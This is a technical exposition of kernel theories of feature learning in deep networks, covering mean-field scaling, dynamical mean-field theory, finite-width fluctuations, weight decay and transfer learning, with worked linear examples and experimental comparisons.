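The paper reports one comparison of standard and mean-field scaling, using networks with four ReLU layers and 1000 CIFAR-10 images. Mean-field scaling gave a substantially lower test error. The expected squared error at a new input is the sum of the squared error of the average prediction (the bias) and the variance of predictions across networks. Nearly all the improvement came from lower variance, and the bias was similar under both scalings.

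The scale factors explain this. At width 4000, mean-field scaling divides the readout variance by 4000. The hidden-layer kernels grow in response, by a factor of about 3.9 per layer, or 238.5 in total. This growth only partly offsets the reduction, so predictions vary much less between networks. At low temperature the factor cancels from the mean prediction, so the bias does not change.

Ringel and colleagues expect mean-field scaling to improve the average prediction itself, by letting the network learn components that a rescaled kernel cannot learn from the same data. The paper's experiments do not contradict this, because a rescaled kernel should do well in the conditions tested. The synthetic tasks had either a linear target or the same target for every input, so there was nothing of higher degree to learn, and the image tasks had at most about 1.3 examples per input dimension. According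 to the paper itself, other tasks may show a clear difference in bias.

*Kernel Renormalization in Bayesian Deep Neural Networks* suggests that fully connected networks may need far more examples than neurons before a richer adaptation appears. This is plausible for targets that spread over many directions, but too strong as a general rule, because adaptation already helps at $P$ proportional to $d$ when the target has a staircase, such as the sum of a linear and a quadratic function of one direction. On such a target, the ansatz predicts the same average output at $T\to0$ as the infinite-width network, so it must fail if the network learns the quadratic part. Sampling networks on this linear-plus-quadratic target in mean-field scaling and measuring their bias would test this directly.

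The paper's argument for a better baseline is still reasonable. Allowing one free scale factor per layer removes much of the gap between finite networks and the infinite-width limit, so a test that compares an adaptive theory only with that limit can credit adaptation with improvements that rescaling alone explains. This objection does not apply to the convolutional experiment in which the number of examples grew as $d^{3/4}$, because a single factor cannot change the exponent.

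### Local scaling in convolutional networks

In a convolutional network the scale factor becomes a matrix over patches. Let $Q_{ij}(x,x')$ be the infinite-width similarity between patch $i$ of one input and patch $j$ of another. For one convolutional layer with $N_w$ patches, the effective kernel is

$$\frac1{N_w}\sum_{i,j=1}^{N_w}q_{ij}\,Q_{ij}(x,x').$$

With infinitely many channels, $q$ is the identity matrix, so the kernel compares each patch only with the patch at the same position. When the number of channels is finite, training can make the kernel give more weight to informative patches and compare patches at different positions. This is *local* kernel scaling. Unlike a single scale factor, it changes the average prediction even at zero temperature.

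Local scaling can also save data. In the linear example with $N_w=10$ patches of $S=50$ entries, the target is $\sum_ia_i^*(w^*\cdot x_i)$. If $q_{ij}$ became proportional to $a_i^*a_j^*$, the kernel would reduce to the inner product of two combined patches, $\sum_ia_i^*x_i$ and $\sum_ja_j^*x'_j$. Each combined patch has 50 entries, while the full input has 500, so about 50 examples would be enough to learn $w^*$. Kernel adaptation instead saves data by amplifying $w^*$ within each patch.

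For deeper networks, *Kernel Renormalization in Bayesian Deep Neural Networks* gives $q$ one row for every path from the output to a patch of the first layer. To keep the calculation tractable, the paper fixes the effect of the non-linearity at its infinite-width value. It tests the result on a four-layer error-function network trained on 500 images to distinguish pullovers from coats. With 125 channels, the average predictions on individual test images differed appreciably from the infinite-width ones, and the theory reproduced much of that difference image by image. Using fewer channels lowered the training loss but raised the test error, so the extra flexibility did not help on this task.

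The agreement was looser with ten classes. The theory correctly predicted the trend in accuracy for a three-layer error-function network but overestimated many of the shifts in its average outputs. For a ReLU network, it underestimated both training and test accuracy. The number of order parameters grows quickly. A three-layer linear network with ten classes already needs 756 of them for 500 training images, and the paper suggests that replacing so many quantities by their most probable values may cause part of the remaining error.

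## Kernels that change during training

The equilibrium theories describe where noisy training ends up once the initial weights no longer matter. Ordinary training adds no such noise and usually stops much earlier, so its result depends on how the kernels changed along the way. Bordelon and Pehlevan's 2022 *dynamical mean-field theory* tracks these changes. Training here means continuous-time gradient descent from random initial weights, at first without weight decay.

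The main control parameter is $\gamma_0=\sqrt{\chi/N}$, which mean-field scaling, with $\chi$ proportional to the width, keeps fixed as the width grows. If $\gamma_0$ is close to zero, tiny changes in many weights are enough to fit the targets and the kernels barely change, which theorists call *lazy* training. If it is of order one or more, the hidden layers have to change, and training is *rich*. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin et al., 2026) shows the contrast in a network of 200 ReLU neurons that learns from a teacher network with three. When the output was multiplied by 0.1, the neurons' weights grew and clustered around the teacher's three directions, but when it was multiplied by 30, they barely moved, although the loss still fell.

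### Why a kernel needs two times

During training, a weight is its random initial value plus all the updates so far. The pre-activation of a neuron in layer $l$ is therefore the sum of a term from the initial weights and a term from the accumulated updates, both applied to the current activations of the layer below.

The second part produces a new kind of kernel. An update made at an earlier time $t'$ changed the weight from neuron $j$ by an amount proportional to that neuron's activation at $t'$. At time $t$ this change multiplies the neuron's activation at $t$. Summing over $j$ gives

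$$Q^{(l)}_{\mu\alpha}(t,t')=\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^N\phi\big(h_j^{(l)}(x_\mu,t)\big)\,\phi\big(h_j^{(l)}(x_\alpha,t')\big),$$

the similarity between the layer's response to one input now and its response to another input then. The gradient kernel $G^{(l)}_{\mu\alpha}(t,t')$ gets two times for the same reason. (Mean-field scaling makes gradients small, so Bordelon and Pehlevan multiply both the learning rate and $G$ by $\chi$, which keeps them of order one.) The tangent kernel, which moves the outputs, needs $Q$ and $G$ only at equal times.

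Averaging over the initial weights gives the kernels a probability of the form $e^{NS}$, where $S$ depends only on the kernels and related order parameters. As the width $N$ goes to infinity, with the number of examples and the training time fixed, a single kernel trajectory dominates, so networks with different initial weights have the same kernels throughout training.

### The path of one neuron

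On this path the neurons of a layer are independent, so one representative neuron is enough. Let $e_\alpha(t)=y_\alpha-f_\alpha(t)$ be the remaining error on example $\alpha$, $z$ the signal that backpropagation sends down to the neuron, and $g=z\,\phi'(h)$. The neuron obeys

$$h_\mu^{(l)}(t)=u_\mu^{(l)}(t)+\gamma_0\int_0^t dt'\sum_{\alpha}\Big[e_\alpha(t')\,Q^{(l-1)}_{\mu\alpha}(t,t')+A^{(l-1)}_{\mu\alpha}(t,t')\Big]\,g^{(l)}_\alpha(t'),$$

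$$z_\mu^{(l)}(t)=r_\mu^{(l)}(t)+\gamma_0\int_0^t dt'\sum_{\alpha}\Big[e_\alpha(t')\,G^{(l+1)}_{\mu\alpha}(t,t')+B^{(l)}_{\mu\alpha}(t,t')\Big]\,\phi\big(h^{(l)}_\alpha(t')\big).$$

The terms $u$ and $r$ come from the initial weights. They are Gaussian, with covariances $Q^{(l-1)}(t,t')$ and $G^{(l+1)}(t,t')$, and they change over time because the layers around them change. $A$ and $B$ appear because the same initial weight matrix carries activations up and gradients down. During training, gradients that have passed through this matrix change the activations below it, so those activations are no longer independent of the matrix. With one hidden layer, $A$ and $B$ vanish.

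The kernels determine the neuron's path, and the average over many such neurons determines the kernels. Bordelon and Pehlevan solve the two together by iteration:

1. Guess all the kernels, for example by their values before training.
2. Compute the tangent kernel from the guess and solve for the outputs and errors over time.
3. For every layer, draw many random samples of $u$ and $r$ and follow the neuron's path for each.
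4. Average the products of activations, and of gradients, over the samples to get new kernels.
5. Mix the new kernels with the old ones and go back to step 2.

With three hidden layers this took about 15 rounds to converge.

Only $u$ and $r$ are Gaussian in this scheme. The pre-activation $h$ depends non-linearly on their values throughout training, so its sampled distribution need not be Gaussian. The equilibrium theories had to replace a non-linear neuron's distribution with the closest Gaussian or expand around one. In a ReLU network of width 2000 with one hidden layer, the pre-activations stayed nearly Gaussian for small $\gamma_0$ and became skewed and heavy-tailed for large $\gamma_0$, in agreement with the sampled distributions.

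### A case that can be solved by hand

Take one hidden layer with $\phi(h)=h$ and one training example, with self-similarity 1 and target $y$. The two equations reduce to

$$\frac{dh}{dt}=\gamma_0\,e\,z,\qquad \frac{dz}{dt}=\gamma_0\,e\,h,$$

and $h$ and $z$ start as independent standard Gaussian numbers. The sum $h+z$ grows by a factor $e^{\theta}$, where $\theta=\gamma_0\int e\,dt$, and the difference $h-z$ shrinks by the same factor. Averaging over the random starts gives

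$$Q=G=\cosh2\theta,\qquad f=\frac{\langle zh\rangle}{\gamma_0}=\frac{\sinh2\theta}{\gamma_0},$$

so both kernels equal $\sqrt{1+\gamma_0^2f^2}$. The tangent kernel is $\Theta=Q+G$, and the error follows

$$\frac{de}{dt}=-2\sqrt{1+\gamma_0^2\,(y-e)^2}\;e.$$

For $y=1$ this gives:

| $\gamma_0$ | Activation kernel at the end | Time until 1% of the error is left |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 2.30 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 1.80 |
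| 3 | 3.16 | 0.97 |
| 10 | 10.05 | 0.37 |

In the lazy limit the error decays exponentially. For large $\gamma_0$ it falls slowly at first, because the kernel is still small, and then quickly once the kernel has grown. Bordelon and Pehlevan derive the same equation for many training examples that have no similarity to one another. In that case the kernel grows only in the direction of the targets.

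Expanding in powers of $\gamma_0^2$ works as badly here as the expansion in $1/N$ did at equilibrium. For $\gamma_0=3$ the true final kernel is 3.16, but the expansion gives 5.5 with the first correction and −4.6 after adding the second.

### Accuracy and cost

Bordelon and Pehlevan tested the full scheme on networks of width 2500 with three hidden layers of tanh neurons, trained on ten CIFAR-10 images. The theory matched the loss curves, the distributions of pre-activations and the final kernels. When they varied the network width, the theoretical and measured kernels agreed nearly perfectly from a width of about 500.

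Approximations that take less computation failed where the full equations still worked. Setting $A=B=0$, which amounts to using independent initial weights for the forward and backward passes, underestimates how far the kernels move in deep networks. In a linear network with five hidden layers of width 1000 and $\gamma_0=1$, this approximation, the leading correction in $\gamma_0^2$, and a frozen tangent kernel all failed to track the true loss.

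The test used only ten images because solving the equations takes a lot of time and memory. With $P$ examples and $T$ time points, each kernel is a table with $PT$ rows and columns. Solving the equations takes time proportional to $(PT)^3$, whereas training a network of width $N$ takes time proportional to $PN^2T$. For 1000 examples and 100 time points, one layer's kernel has ten billion entries, or 40 gigabytes at four bytes each. Solving the equations is faster than training the network only if $N$ is much larger than $PT$, which is 100,000 here. An earlier exact method by Yang and Hu, which leads to the same limit, takes exponential time.

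Even without solving the equations, one can predict that training at fixed $\gamma_0$ should look the same at any sufficiently large width. Bordelon and Pehlevan trained convolutional networks with four hidden layers on two CIFAR-10 classes, using 250 and 500 channels. The test loss and the last layer's alignment with the targets followed nearly the same curves at both widths, and both changed faster at larger $\gamma_0$. With six hidden layers, the losses still agreed, but the kernels of the deeper layers differed between widths.

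### Chance differences between finite networks

Without noise in training, two networks of the same width $N$ differ only because their initial weights differ. In *Dynamics of Finite Width Kernel and Prediction Fluctuations*, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2023) calculate the resulting spread in kernels and predictions, which is of relative order $1/\sqrt N$. They combine the spread that each kernel would have if nothing else varied with the response of every order parameter to small changes in the others. These responses pass the random deviations from layer to layer, and from the kernels to the errors and back.

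In lazy training, each network's tangent kernel differs from the average by some amount $\delta\Theta$ and stays fixed, so the error does not affect it. In the example above with $y=1$, and with the network's initial output subtracted, the error is $e^{-\Theta t}$. The mean of $\Theta$ is 2, so a small deviation changes the error by $-t\,e^{-2t}\,\delta\Theta$. The spread in the error is zero at the start, peaks at $t=0.5$ and fades as every network fits its target. At width 256 the standard deviation of $\Theta$ is 0.125, and the error's spread peaks at 2.3 per cent of the target. Bordelon and Pehlevan checked their general lazy formula on 500 ReLU networks of width 100, trained on ten examples, and it predicted the measured variance well.

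In rich training the kernel responds to the errors, and this can reduce the spread. In the linear example, the quantity $\Theta^2-4\gamma_0^2f^2$ never changes during training, at any width. Since the initial output is close to zero and the final output equals $y$, the final kernel is

$$\Theta_{\text{end}}\approx\sqrt{\Theta_{\text{start}}^2+4\gamma_0^2y^2}.$$

The random initial weights affect only the first term, and the target determines the second. With $y=1$ and width 256, the relative spread of the tangent kernel falls from 6.3 per cent at the start of training to 3.1 per cent at the end for $\gamma_0=1$, and to 0.6 per cent for $\gamma_0=3$. The spread can rise temporarily during training, because networks that are further along in fitting the target also have kernels that have grown more.

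Non-linear networks behave similarly. Bordelon and Pehlevan trained 1000 one-hidden-layer tanh networks of width 256 on a single example. The variance of the tangent kernel rose at first, then fell below its initial value. The prediction for a second input, with similarity 0.5 to the training input, still varied across networks at the end of training, but less for larger $\gamma_0$.

The total variance grows with the number of training examples $P$, because each training error has its own random deviation with a variance of order $1/N$, and these variances add up to order $P/N$. In linear networks with one hidden layer, the leading correction described the training error well for small $P$ but failed when $P$ became comparable to $N$. The equilibrium theories have the same difficulty at that ratio, although their networks differ from one another because they are sampled from a posterior.

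In a linear network of depth four, the variance of the activation kernels accumulated from layer to layer in the forward pass, and the variance of the gradient kernels accumulated in the backward pass. Stronger feature learning widened these differences between layers, and the variance of the training error could peak higher than in a lazy network. But the kernels grew faster than their spread, so the relative fluctuation still fell.

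### Large learning rates and realistic widths

Gradient descent with a step size $\eta$ multiplies the error on one example by about $1-\eta\Theta$ per step, which is stable only while $\Theta$ stays below $2/\eta$. In rich training the kernel can grow until it reaches this limit and then oscillate around it, a regime called the *edge of stability*. In the linear example with $\eta=0.2$ and $y=1$, this happens for $\gamma_0$ above about 4.9. In two-layer networks of width 500, the variance between networks decreased during training, even after the kernel had reached the limit, and the infinite-width equations still described the average kernel.

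The test on a full image task, CIFAR-10, was less favourable. Bordelon and Pehlevan trained eight ReLU convolutional networks of depth six at each of several widths. If width affected only the spread between networks, averaging their outputs would remove most of the difference between widths. But the averaged predictions of narrow networks still improved more slowly and ended up less accurate. Bordelon and Pehlevan attribute this to a shift of order $1/N$ in the average tangent kernel. The fitted training speed changed in proportion to $1/N$ down to about 100 channels, below which higher-order corrections matter. When they rescaled time by the fitted speed, the averaged loss curves of all widths coincided.

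So at these widths the infinite-width kernel correctly predicts the shape of the learning curve but not its timing. The theory gives the correction in principle, but computing it in general requires a table with $P^4T^4$ entries, which is a trillion for ten examples and 100 time points.

### Regression with the final kernel

The kernel's path during training matters less if the network's final predictions can be calculated from the final kernel alone. This is true of ReLU networks trained by gradient descent with weight decay, whose predictions equal those of regression with their own final tangent kernel. In the dynamical equations, weight decay multiplies the contribution of the initial weights by $e^{-\lambda t}$ and shrinks old updates in the same way. Late in training, only recent updates are left, and the network made those with a kernel close to the final one. Without weight decay,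 updates from every stage of training remain, each made with the kernel at that time.

Weight decay can also destroy the network's function. In the linear example it adds $-\lambda h$ and $-\lambda z$ to the two equations. The growing combination $h+z$ then stops changing when $\gamma_0e=\lambda$, which leaves the output at

$$f=y-\frac{\lambda}{\gamma_0}.$$

A non-zero solution requires $\gamma_0y>\lambda$. Otherwise weight decay shrinks both the kernel and the output to zero. This always happens in an infinitely wide lazy network, because its hidden layer doesn't learn. Bordelon and Pehlevan found the same benefit of feature learning in ReLU networks of width 1000, where the final loss fell as $\gamma_0$ increased.

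In the linear example with $\gamma_0=1$ and $y=1$, noiseless gradient descent without weight decay ends with an activation kernel of 1.41, while the equations that Lauditi and colleagues derive for noisy training give 1.62 as the temperature goes to zero.

Lauditi and colleagues compared the adaptive kernels with fixed ones on two CIFAR-10 classes, using networks with one hidden layer of width 5000 and $\gamma_0=0.3$. The adaptive kernels for weight decay and for noisy training both predicted the networks' test loss. Both also had a lower test loss than the fixed Gaussian-process kernel, except in a narrow range of small training sets where the adaptive networks overfitted.

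Lower variance between networks explained the benefit of mean-field scaling in *Kernel Renormalization in Bayesian Deep Neural Networks*, but it cannot explain this gap. Lauditi and colleagues used only the mean prediction of the fixed-kernel baseline, which has no variance, so the gap must come from a better mean prediction. A rescaled kernel might account for part of the gap, but the published comparison does not include one.

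The evidence for deep networks is weaker. In five-layer ReLU networks trained on 1000 CIFAR-10 images, the kernels aligned more with the targets as $\gamma_0$ grew, starting with the last layer. To compare these kernels with theory, Lauditi and colleagues started their solver from the trained networks' kernels plus random noise, and it returned to them. This shows that the measured kernels are a stable solution of the equations, but the solver might not find them from a starting point farther away, and other solutions may exist.

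### Learning a second task

A theory of the whole training path can also cover a second round of training on new data. *Transfer Learning in Infinite Width Feature Learning Networks* (Lauditi, Bordelon and Pehlevan, 2025) does this by letting the two times of each kernel range over both rounds. With one hidden layer, the second round depends on the first only through each neuron's values of $h$ and $z$ at the end of the first round. In deeper networks, it depends on the full history of the first round.

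A linear network with one hidden layer shows when the first task helps. Suppose the targets of both tasks are linear functions of $d$ random input entries, and let $\alpha$ be the cosine of the angle between their two directions. If the first task has unlimited data, its kernel grows along its own direction by $c=\sqrt{1+\gamma_0^2}-1$, the same growth as in the single-example calculation. Then freeze the hidden layer and retrain only the readout on $P$ examples of the second task. With $\nu=P/d$, the remaining test error, as a fraction of the target's variance, is

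$$(1-\nu)\Big[1-\alpha^2\Big(1-\frac1{(1+c\nu)^2}\Big)\Big].$$

With $\gamma_0=3$ and $\nu=0.2$, the error is 0.80 for a network trained only on the second task, 0.70 for one whose first task had $\alpha=0.5$, and 0.39 for one whose two tasks were the same. Pretraining on unlimited data never increases the error in this setting.

Pretraining on limited data can hurt because the kernel also grows along a random direction that reflects chance features of the first training set, and along mixtures of this direction and the true one. Extremely rich pretraining can also hurt. As $\gamma_0\to\infty$, the kernel keeps only one direction, and even if that direction is exactly the first task's, the error on the second task can't fall below $1-\alpha^2$. For $\alpha=0.5$ this bound is 0.75, and a network trained from scratch does better once $P$ exceeds $d/4$.

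The non-linear experiments used one-hidden-layer ReLU networks of width 20,000, and the theory's curves followed the networks closely. Predicting a network's behaviour through two rounds of training is a harder test of the kernel description than matching one final state. Learning a linear function first helped the network learn the square of the same function from 100 examples in 100 dimensions, which is another instance of assisted learning. A first task built from a fifth-degree polynomial did not help with a second-degree one, even though the two directions had an overlap of 0.8. On CIFAR-10, pretraining on 10,000 images of two classes lowered the test loss on 200 images of two other classes at every value of $\gamma_0$ in the second round.

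### Implicit and explicit features

*Investigating the Early Signatures of Feature Learning in Deep Linear Networks* objects that dynamical mean-field theory characterises feature learning only "implicitly", as the solution of equations for the order parameters, without giving explicit expressions for the features that gradient descent learns. The theory also usually keeps the training set fixed while the width grows, so it provides little information about how the features depend on the amount and structure of the data.

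The paper's alternative is a setting simple enough for an explicit answer, a linear network of any depth that takes one gradient step of size $\eta$. At infinite width, the kernel of layer $l$ after the step is

$$Q^{(l)}=Q^{(0)}+\frac{\eta^2}{P^2}\,\frac{l(l+1)(2l+1)}{6}\;Q^{(0)}yy^{\top}Q^{(0)}.$$

The new term is one feature that contains the targets. Its coefficient is 1 in the first layer, 5 in the second, 14 in the third and 385 in the tenth, so a single step changes deep layers far more than shallow ones.

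With this feature alone, regression with the new kernel gives the old prediction multiplied by a constant of at least one. The constant undoes part of the shrinkage caused by the noise term $T$ in the regression formula, and equals one if $T$ is zero. If the inputs vary equally in all directions, the step never beats the original kernel with a well-chosen $T$. It helps if the inputs vary more strongly along one direction and the targets depend on that direction strongly enough compared with their noise.

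The objection is strongest for non-linear networks. For linear ones, the dynamical theory can also give explicit formulas, such as $\sqrt{1+\gamma_0^2f^2}$, and it covers the whole of training, while the one-step result covers only the first update. For a ReLU network trained on photographs, however, the theory's output is a large numerical table. The table shows that images of the same class have moved closer together, but not which shape or colour brought them together. Since the equations accept any inputs, one could add test images that differ in only one such property and see which of them are similar under the trained kernel, much as people run experiments on the networks themselves.
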